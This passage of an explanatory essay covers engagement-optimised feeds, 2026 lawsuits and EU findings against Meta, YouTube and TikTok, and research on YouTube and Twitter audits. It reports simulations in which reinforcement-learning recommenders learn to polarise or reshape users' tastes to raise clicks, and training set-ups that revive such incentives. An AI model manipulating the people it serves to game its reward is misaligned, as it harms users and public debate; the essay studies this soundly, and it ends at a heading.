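A lot of evidence suggests that the companies wanted engagement. Both sell advertising, and people who stay longer see more of it. In his bow-tie argument, Goodrow openly preferred a video that might not teach the viewer anything. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's staff were worried about a decline in comments and shares during 2017, which gave the company a commercial reason to reward them, whatever it said about well-being. And if Zuckerberg knew about the side effects and still refused a fix that would reduce interactions too much, he chose to accept those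 effects, and nobody had misunderstood the metric.

The case that engagement was a mistaken objective is also strong. YouTube accepted a 20 percent fall in views to get rid of clickbait. Facebook's leaders presented a change as good for users, and its effects surprised the company's researchers. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, argued in *You and the Algorithm* (2021) that the company had no commercial interest in sensational content, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it and users who have a bad time eventually leave. If he was right, short-term engagement was a poor proxy even for profit. Watch time recovered after YouTube demoted tabloid videos, which supports his argument, although this is one episode described by the executive responsible.

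One way to judge whether engagement was a mistaken objective or the one a company wanted is to see whether the company makes a fix that means giving up something it values. Facebook lost nothing measurable by removing the points for angry faces, so that correction fits both readings. Its refusal to extend the fix for long chains of shares supports the view that it wanted engagement. YouTube's change in 2012 looks more like the correction of a mistake, but the company gave up views in return for watch time, which also brings in advertising, so the change is weaker evidence of concern for users than it seems.

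Both explanations can be true of the same feed. Facebook could have wanted more comments without wanting angrier ones, then decided that fixing the problem was too expensive. In that case, the specification failure became a deliberate policy once the company understood it and kept it.

### What an American jury decided

Lawsuits have produced evidence about intent and harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent.

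The award for negligence is consistent with an honest mistake, because negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. Punitive damages require more, and according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), jurors found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. In California, malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so the finding doesn't mean that anyone wanted to hurt children. It fits a company that wanted engagement and knowingly accepted the risk. Jurors had also seen an internal Meta document with the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens."

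That document is good evidence that Meta wanted young users. It says nothing about which reward trained the feed.

The verdict is also far from a finding about recommendation. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that jurors were told not to consider the content K.G.M. had seen. Her lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Designers build these features by hand, and even a feed in date order can scroll endlessly. A flawed reward would show up mainly in the system's choice of posts, and the instruction made that choice hard to argue about.

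Her lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not that the apps were the only cause of her illness. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it is closer to television than to social media, and said she had watched an average of one minute a day of Shorts, its endlessly scrolling short videos.

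Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts have repeatedly rejected the premise behind the verdicts, and that lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The US National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) concluded that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. This finding weakens any attempt to generalise from K.G.M., but it doesn't contradict the verdict, because an app could seriously harm a few people, help others and have almost no effect on the average.

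In June the trial judge refused requests for a new trial, and in July both companies filed notices of appeal, according to WTOP News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026).

### Settlements and a second verdict

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta and set a penalty of $375 million. A lawyer for the state told jurors that engagement and children's time were the intended output of Meta's algorithms, which would mean that engagement was the objective the company wanted. But WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) reports that the jury was applying a law on unfair business practices. It found that Meta had made misleading statements and taken advantage of children's inexperience, partly by hiding what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. Neither finding required jurors to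 decide what the feed maximised. Meta said it would appeal.

In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. The trial could have revealed much more about how the company designs its feeds, but it lasted less than ten days. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled with 52 attorneys general and admitted no wrongdoing. It puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, while other reports give $18 billion. Part of the money depends on whether Meta's competitors accept similar terms.

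The settlement restricts teenagers' use of the feed more than it changes the feed itself. Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* lists a two-hour daily limit for under-18s across Facebook and Instagram, a block on most features between midnight and 6 am, and pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use. Teenagers can choose a feed in date order, but Meta may keep its personalised recommendations and can still rank posts for engagement within the two hours. These terms work like the limits on the cooling controller, which restricted what it could do without changing its reward.

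A second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict because the two teenage plaintiffs settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and then with Snap, which owns Snapchat, after jury selection had begun. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that thousands of lawsuits remain and that the next test trials should begin in March 2027. Settlements are poor evidence either way, because a company may pay to avoid the risk and publicity of a trial it expects to win.

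### Europe's findings on the recommender

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing what a feed optimises, because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. A platform can break this law even if its recommender works as the company intended, so regulators don't have to prove that anyone misspecified an objective.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found against TikTok over endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data and risk assessments, published research and expert interviews. In July it made a similar finding against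 Meta. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Facebook and Instagram to make their recommender "less engagement-oriented", but calls the legal basis for the decision contestable.

On 6 November 2026, the Commission issued a further finding, about TikTok's recommendation algorithm itself. It objects that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed shows, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that a senior official admitted the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

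All three findings are preliminary. The companies can still contest them, and the Commission had made no final decision on any of them by that date. If it confirms the findings against TikTok, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission has suggested, among other things, that TikTok stop using viewing time as an indicator when it recommends videos. This might do less than it appears to, because a feed can use viewing time as an input, to guess what a person likes, or as a target to increase. The target would remain if TikTok's engineers still picked the winners of their A/B tests by total time in the app, so a regulator that wants a less engagement-oriented feed has to look at those tests too.

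### Why the two readings need different remedies

If engagement was a mistaken objective, the remedy is a better measure, which the company has its own reasons to adopt. But a better measure might not change anything if engagement was what the company wanted.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has two versions of a feed. People spend 60 minutes a day on version A and are glad of 40 of them. They spend 50 minutes on version B and are glad of 45. A company that measures only time will choose A. If it also surveys its users, it can see that B gives them five more worthwhile minutes and 15 fewer that they regret. It will then switch to B if it wants satisfied users, but if it wants advertising revenue and every minute earns the same, it will keep A despite knowing that users regret more of their time on it.

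To change that decision, someone has to change what the company gains from it. If each regretted minute cost the company as much as a minute of advertising earns, A would be worth 60 − 20 = 40 and B would be worth 50 − 5 = 45, so the company would choose B. Any charge above two-thirds of a minute's revenue has the same effect. Courts and regulators can impose such costs only crudely, through damages and fines. They can also limit use, as Meta's settlement does, or require a feed that users control. None of these remedies needs a better reward function, but someone still has to measure the harm well enough to put a price on it.

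The two remedies overlap when unhappy users leave. If people who regret their evenings on version A delete the app within a year, B earns more in the long run, and a company that measured for long enough would switch without a fine. This gives companies a reason to run longer tests and ask people what they valued. The incentive is weaker for users who regret the time but can't stop, because they keep bringing in revenue. It doesn't help people outside the app, such as Polish voters who never use Facebook but have to live with angrier political campaigns.

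## Do recommender systems learn to change their users?

A recommender system can get more clicks by choosing videos that better suit a person's tastes or by changing those tastes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms change them. He wrote that these algorithms are typically designed to maximise clicks, and that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. It is easier to choose items that a predictable person will click on, and Russell says that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Among the consequences he lists are the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

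His argument makes four separate claims:

- A recommender would get more clicks by changing its users than by serving them as they are.
- A learning algorithm can discover this.
- Recommenders in use have discovered it.
- The change pushes people towards extreme views.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise a system's score, "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden, for example because training never connects today's recommendation with next month's clicks.

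### A two-day example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an app recommends one video a day to Ann for two days. She has a 50 percent chance of clicking on a gardening video and a 30 percent chance for a true-crime video. Gardening recommendations don't change her tastes, but a true-crime recommendation on the first day raises her chance of clicking on another one the next day to 80 percent.

A learner that counts only the next click recommends gardening on the first day, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. The rise to 80 percent comes too late to affect the score for that choice. A learner that counts both days compares 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks for gardening with 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 for true crime, and recommends true crime. If it discounts the second day by a factor γ, it prefers true crime when

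0.3 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

which means when γ is above two-thirds.

Whether changing Ann's tastes gets more clicks also depends on how easily they change. If the first true-crime video raised her chance of clicking on another to only 60 percent, true crime would get an average of 0.9 clicks over the two days, and both learners would stick to gardening videos.

A recommender trained only to get the next click can still change people. For example, each gardening video it shows Ann might make her keener on gardening. But its training doesn't reward it for choosing videos because of that effect.

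### Learning to polarise simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a learning algorithm an opportunity to change its users. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one of five readers, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" reader starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. Showing partisan readers an article from the opposing side raises their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 percent.

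The learner used Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm that estimates how much total reward each action will lead to. Its only inputs were how many articles of each kind it had recommended and how many the reader had clicked on. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their responses to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist reader, since no recommendation would change that reader.

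Showing the strong-left reader some right-wing articles first can produce more clicks overall. Thirty left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks from this reader. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the reader's click rate to the maximum, they would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 left-wing articles would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The simulation shows that an RL algorithm can find a way to change people if one exists, but Kasirzadeh and Evans built the way to do so into the simulator. They based it on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. In their simulator, only opposing articles change anyone, and their only effect is to make partisans more partisan.

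A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It made ten random recommendations and then kept choosing the source with the best record so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the learner adopted the polarising strategy even though safer policies earned similar rewards. However, about a third of the random articles would come from the side a partisan reader opposes, so the crude recommender also polarises people, by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a recommender that didn't change its readers would do as well.

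### Moving people to where they are predictable

A simulation that Russell co-authored comes closer to his own argument. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents each person's tastes as a point on a circle. People whose tastes are near either of two points choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. People also move towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, an idea the researchers adapted from economics.

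The team compared a system that maximises immediate engagement with an RL system that maximises engagement over the whole interaction. They scored the items people chose in three ways: by people's tastes at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with a feed of random items.

| System | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes after a random feed |
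|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The RL system produced 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted system by gathering people in one region of the circle, far from where they began. Judged by their original tastes, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The short-sighted system pushed people in the same direction, but not as far.

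The penalty in the last row favours items that would also have suited people's initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. It worked, but engagement was about 30 percent lower than with ordinary RL, and also lower than with the short-sighted system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

Because a real platform can't observe tastes directly, the team trained a neural network to infer them and predict how they would change, using records of what simulated people had seen and chosen. Its predictions correctly ranked the RL systems with and without the penalty, but they made the unpenalised one look less harmful than it was, with a combined score of 8.91 when the true score was 6.33. A platform that relied on such a model could underestimate how much its feed was changing people.

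These results also depend on the experimental set-up. Carroll and colleagues say they chose one in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate people, and that not every real setting will be like that.

### People who come to like what they see

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a model in which changing people takes no planning at all. They represent a person's tastes, p, and each item, q, as arrows of length 1. The person's affinity for an item, p·q, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and somewhere in between otherwise. After each recommendation, the person's tastes become

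new p ∝ p + η(p·q)q

where η controls how easily the person changes. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

Suppose η is 0.1 and Ann has an affinity of only 0.2 for true crime. If the feed recommends the same true-crime video every time, her affinity for it rises to 0.81 after 20 recommendations and 0.99 after 40. Any item she likes even slightly will score almost as well as a perfect match if it is recommended often enough, so Dean and Morgenstern call maximising affinity an "almost trivial" goal. A recommender therefore has little to gain from planning ahead.

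The polarising strategy that Q-learning found would also be pointless here. Replacing q with its exact opposite changes the person's tastes in the same way, because the two minus signs in the formula cancel. But the opposite item earns a negative score as long as the person dislikes it, so a learner would do better to recommend what the person already likes.

People's tastes still change in this model, even though a recommender has almost no incentive to change them. Even the item closest to someone's tastes gradually pulls them towards it, so keeping tastes fixed takes deliberate effort. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a random mixture of items can hold a person's tastes roughly steady if the catalogue is varied enough and the person becomes less changeable over time. A listener whose tastes lie between jazz and folk would get some of each, in proportions that balance their effects.

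The model leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern note would have the opposite effect. If Ann got tired of true crime after ten videos, repeating the same recommendation would be a poor strategy, and planning ahead would matter again. Whether a recommender gains by changing people therefore depends on how people respond to it, and anyone building a simulator has to make assumptions about that response.

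### Predictable people need not be extreme

None of these simulations tests Russell's claim that people with extreme views are more predictable. In the study by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the centrist and the strong partisans all start with a 40 percent chance of clicking on their favourite source. The partisans become easier to please only because the simulator can polarise them but cannot make anyone keener on the centre. Carroll and colleagues represent preferences as positions on a circle, so none is more extreme than another.

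In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the outcome depends on whether everyone sees the same content. Earlier research with this model found that showing everyone the same content splits them into two opposing camps. With personalised recommendations, each person's tastes can instead converge on the nearest available item, which may well be moderate. Tastes become narrower, and therefore more predictable, but not necessarily more extreme, as with someone who clicks on every gardening video and nothing else.

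Predictable users also don't necessarily click more, since someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Russell's argument holds only if people with extreme views click more often on what the system recommends, and researchers could establish that only with records that link people's clicks to their political views.

### How selection can bring the incentive back

Many recommenders predict only the next response, which might leave them with no incentive to change people. Krueger and colleagues tested whether such an incentive can still arise. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always earns half a point more than the other in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that counts only the current round should choose that action every time, just as the next-click learner recommends gardening to Ann.

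With ordinary training, agents almost always did so. The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often began to give up points now for more points later, although each was still trained only on its current reward. Learners that happened to behave this way tended to have higher scores when the procedure chose which ones to copy, so the behavior spread. The same happened in a prediction task, where learners predicted one number badly because this made another easier to predict later.

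Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Putting an article at the top of the feed always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who weren't interested in the top article visited less often. Readers therefore changed however the recommender was trained, but population-based training changed their interests faster and further. Among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, population-based training changed readers more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, so better prediction alone doesn't explain the difference.

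Companies do something similar when they use A/B tests to choose between versions of a feed. Suppose one version recommends gardening to people like Ann and another recommends true crime. Gardening gets more clicks in a one-day test (0.5 to 0.3), but true crime gets more in a two-day test (1.1 to 1.0), even though neither version models the second day. Longer tests, which help a company notice unhappy users leaving, can therefore also favour versions that change people in profitable ways.

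Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, which search much less widely than population-based training does, so the comparison is only an analogy.

As a remedy, the researchers kept moving learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner changed its users, the next would get the benefit. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation. An A/B test that reassigned people to a new version every day would follow the same principle, but it would make lasting effects hard to measure, including good ones.

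Regular retraining can also change people without any such selection. Suppose a next-click recommender shows a random tenth of its gardening fans a true-crime video each day to keep learning about their tastes. Each person shown one then has an 80 percent chance of clicking on true crime. The model retrains overnight, correctly predicts this and recommends more true crime to those people. If nothing moves people back, more than half the gardening fans will have switched after a week, even though the next-click objective never rewarded the system for changing their tastes.

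Repeating its own actions can also mislead a learner. Krueger and colleagues ran the game with the delayed cost five times using Q-learning that ignored future rewards, with no selection between learners. In three runs, the agent still gave up the immediate half-point 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because it mostly repeated its previous action, it usually gave up the half-point after giving it up in the round before. Scores were higher in those rounds, so it learned to associate giving up the half-point with good scores. A recommender might make the same mistake if it recommended true crime mostly to people it had already turned into fans, and its data didn't distinguish them from everyone else.

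### Has any recommender in use learned to do this?

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021) quoted Russell's passage and asked for evidence that this was already happening. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do it, but changing people seemed hard, and any gain in predictability would probably be small compared with noise and with the gain from recommending what people already like. One reply offered the simpler explanation that extreme political content gets immediate clicks, so a system that maximises clicks will recommend it regardless of its later effects on people. Another pointed out that Facebook had experimented with RL for notifications, which might in theory create an incentive to change users. None of the replies identified a deployed system that had learned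 to do so.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that manipulative behaviours "may have been learned in real systems". It cites evidence that changes to recommender algorithms can affect people's moods, beliefs and preferences. This shows that feeds can change people, but not that training favoured the feeds that did. The paper says the question is hard to settle because nearly all popular platforms keep their algorithms secret, and because deciding whether a change in someone is harmful involves a value judgement. Researchers could ask people how they want their preferences to develop, but a platform may have a financial interest in ignoring the answers.

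Evidence from outside the platforms is hard to interpret. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe the evidence for these effects as mixed and complain that almost every paper seems to define them differently. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that bias in the training process can occur even when preferences are fixed, so a feed can become skewed without anyone's tastes changing. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) applies a measure called Barrier-to-Exit to Amazon's book recommendations, estimating how much effort people need to show the system that their preferences have changed. A high barrier could trap people in old tastes, but it could equally result from a system that is slow to update.

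What a system can learn also depends on the period over which its reward is measured. If the reward counts only what people do in a single session, the system could learn to change someone in ways that raise its reward within that session, but it would not be directly rewarded for a political shift that took months. Such a shift would more plausibly come from choosing between versions of the system or repeatedly retraining it.

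### The data that would settle it

Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting its influence on people if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. A platform can't create that world to test its recommender, but it could approximate the test with two kinds of internal data.

One piece of evidence would be a record of the options the system passed over. For each recommendation, the platform would need the predicted chance of a click on the chosen item and on the alternatives. A system that has learned to change people will sometimes recommend an item they are less likely to click. For example, it might recommend true crime to Ann, with a 30 percent predicted chance of a click, instead of gardening, with a 50 percent chance.

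The other is a long experiment. zdgroff suggested giving one group of people a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first group had become more predictable. A platform could do this by giving one group its normal feed and the other a random selection for several months, then showing both groups the same random selection.

| Explanation | Does the system pass over likelier clicks? | Do the groups' tastes differ afterwards? |
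|---|---|---|
| It serves people's existing tastes | No | No |
| It changes people as a side effect | No | Yes |
| It has learned to change people | Yes | Yes |

Two yeses would be strong evidence but not proof. A system might give up a click today to introduce someone to a series they would always have enjoyed, and change their tastes only by accident. To check for this, the platform could retrain the system with later clicks scored by the tastes people had at the start, much as Carroll and colleagues do in their penalty. If the system kept giving up clicks in the same way, it was probably helping people discover things that already suited them. If it stopped, its earlier gains had depended on changing people's tastes.

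The platform would have to check its A/B tests separately, because even a version with no long-term reward can win by changing users. It could give the winning and losing versions to new groups for several months, then move everyone to the same feed. If people who had used the winner still clicked more, and on different things, that version had probably won the original test partly by changing users. Surveys of political views before and after would show whether they had also become more extreme.

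## What have audits and experiments found about ranking for engagement?

Researchers outside the platforms seldom get the internal records that would show whether a feed has learned to change its users, so they study feeds with bots, browser extensions and paid volunteers. Their results bear on two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that ranking for engagement shows people posts they say they don't want, and the other is that it changes their politics. The best-known version of the political claim is about YouTube.

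### The claim that YouTube radicalises viewers

In a 2018 *New York Times* article headlined "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer", Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube's recommender responds to people's interests by offering them more and more extreme videos. A year later the newspaper published the story of Caleb Cain, who said that YouTube had drawn him into far-right politics.

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for this pattern in more than 72 million comments on 349 channels. They studied ordinary media channels and three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" discusses controversial subjects such as race and IQ, the "alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies supporting them, and the "alt-right" promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate.

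Many people moved from the milder channels to the extreme ones. Among those who had commented a little on alt-right channels in 2018, 23 percent had earlier commented on alt-lite channels and 8 percent on Intellectual Dark Web channels. The share for the media channels never passed 6 percent.

Comments can't show whether recommendations caused the move, so the team also simulated a viewer who follows five recommendations at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel, the viewer came across an alt-right channel in about 1 in 25 attempts when following suggested channels, and about 1 in 2,000 when following suggested videos. The video simulation ignored the three-quarters or more of suggestions that led outside the channels in the study. The suggestions were not personalised, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they can't make bold claims about the algorithm's role.

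### What viewers did

Browsing records show whether people drift towards extreme videos in practice. In 2021 Homa Hosseinmardi and others published a study of more than 300,000 Americans' browsing between 2016 and 2019. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) summarises the findings of such studies. On average, people did not watch more radical content over the months or as a session went on. Those who watched it also tended to visit similar material elsewhere on the web.

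Annie Chen and others (2023) combined a survey of 1,181 Americans with their browsing records from 2020. Few people watched extremist channels, and most of those who did already held hostile views, according to the survey. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, point out that a recommendation could still have introduced some of them to a channel before they subscribed.

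*Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, gives a different impression, since six of the seven studies it covers on paths to extremist videos implicated the recommender. But a path can exist without many people taking it. For example, one of the seven found extremist videos within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism, which does not show how many viewers made those clicks.

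Averages can also hide harm to a few people. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes researchers who warn that even low levels of amplification can do damage across YouTube's audience. If the recommender radicalised one in 10,000 of YouTube's roughly 247 million American users, that would be about 25,000 people, but an average over a few thousand volunteers would not reveal it.

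### Bots that copy a viewer

Researchers can audit YouTube's recommendations with bots, which are programs that operate an account as a person would. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) describes two such audits, both using bots with no viewing history. In one, about 5 percent of the recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels, and in the other 16 percent did. The paper argues that these figures are probably too low, because the algorithm had no viewing history to base its recommendations on.

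*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* reports an experiment in which bots watched political videos and then followed YouTube's recommendations. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average recommendation moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing bots and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing bots. The recommendations matched the bots' viewing history from the start and became barely more extreme.

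None of this shows what the same viewer would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues made that comparison using "counterfactual bots". For each of 125 real viewing histories, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed recommendations, one by always taking the top sidebar video, one by picking at random from the sidebar, and one by picking at random from the homepage.

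Suppose, using invented scores, that 0 is centrist and higher scores are further right. The real person's next 60 videos average 0.20, and a bot that follows the sidebar averages 0.12. Someone running an ordinary audit would see only the 0.12 and might conclude that YouTube pushes people to the right. The comparison shows that the person watched more partisan videos than the bot did, and researchers using this method attribute the 0.08 difference to the person's own choices.

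On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bots that copied real people. The gap was small for centrists and large for heavy viewers of far-right videos. Another test with mostly far-left viewers gave similar results.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history began watching what a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

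The method treats a person's viewing as a record of what they want, but earlier recommendations may have shaped their tastes over months or years of using YouTube. This weakens it as a test of Russell's claim that recommenders change their users. A bot that picks at random also behaves differently from someone looking for extreme videos. If two of 30 suggestions are far-right, the bot picks one of them once in 15 tries on average, while a determined viewer can pick one every time. The recommender could therefore be more moderate than its most partisan users and still offer them the videos they are looking for.

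### Changing what YouTube recommends

Researchers can also alter the recommendations and see whether people's opinions change. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations.

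The team's 2023 draft describes three of the experiments. People started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five in all. Some people got suggestions that mostly took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an equal mix of both sides. Everyone answered questions about their opinions a week before watching and again afterwards.

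The slanted suggestions changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their opinions. This is good evidence that one sitting with a slanted recommender does little to change most people's opinions. But the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports that people watched for only 23 minutes on average. According to the draft, the design can't rule out effects from long exposure or on especially susceptible people.

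Most of these studies also came after YouTube began recommending fewer "borderline" videos in 2019. YouTube claimed this cut the time people spent watching such content by 50 to 70 percent. If so, the earlier recommender may have behaved quite differently, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues say nobody can now recreate it to check.

The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 are the best evidence about the older system, and they count against a general drift towards extreme videos. But they leave out the recommendations people didn't follow. The experiments with altered recommendations add a little evidence, because the slanted version was more one-sided than YouTube's recommender at the time. Together, the records and experiments make it unlikely that the old recommender radicalised people on a mass scale, but they don't rule out that it radicalised some.

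### What Twitter users said they wanted

Studies of YouTube mostly measure how extreme the recommendations are. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people wanted what the algorithm chose for them. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

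The results below compare engagement ranking with chronological order. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings of chronological tweets varied.

| Rating | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| The author is angry | +0.47 |
| The tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| The tweet is hostile to political opponents | +0.24 |
| How the reader feels about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
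| The reader wants to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| The reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for reward specification. Across all topics, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm selected, but they liked the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the service, so it raised the company's metric while moving the feed's political tweets away from what users said they wanted.

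The chronological feed came from the same accounts people follow, so the comparison mostly rules out those accounts as the cause. Some doubt remains because the algorithm influences whom people follow.

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But hostility fell almost entirely because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers saw fewer tweets from people they disagreed with. A feed that gives users what they say they want could therefore still be bad for political debate, which depends on people who have no say in what that feed shows.

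The researchers built this feed from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already chosen for engagement, and nobody used it. When they broke ties between tweets that a reader wanted equally by choosing the less hostile ones, the feed had much less hostility and no extra tweets from the reader's own side.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found that X's algorithm amplifies posts that conflict with many users' values, especially Democrats'. It also suggests how this could happen. Democrats often reply to such posts to object, and if the algorithm treats replies as a sign of interest, it will show them more of these posts, giving them more to object to. Replies would then be a flawed proxy for interest, and using them would create a feedback loop, but the paper didn't test whether replying causes the amplification.

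### The 2020 election experiments

Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. In one, published in 2023, Andrew Guess and others recruited more than 20,000 volunteers on each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed for up to three months. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these people used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

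Another of these experiments, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut by about a third the content that 23,377 people saw from sources that shared their politics. They saw less uncivil language and more content from sources with opposing politics. None of eight measures of their attitudes changed, including how they felt about the other party and whether they believed false claims.

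For part of the study of chronological feeds, Facebook was using emergency measures around election day that temporarily changed its ranking to reduce misinformation. Chhandak Bagchi and others argued in *Science* in 2024 that people who kept the normal feed therefore saw less misinformation than usual during that time. If so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a milder version of Facebook's ranking. This makes the result harder to apply to ordinary months, but it doesn't show that the usual ranking would have changed anyone's attitudes.

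The experiments also couldn't detect effects that reach everyone. As Milli and colleagues note, ranking changes what people choose to post. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians may write more of them, as a Polish party told Facebook it had done. Those posts also reach people with a chronological feed, so both groups in an experiment would experience angrier politics, and comparing them would not reveal the change.

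### Switching X's algorithm on and off

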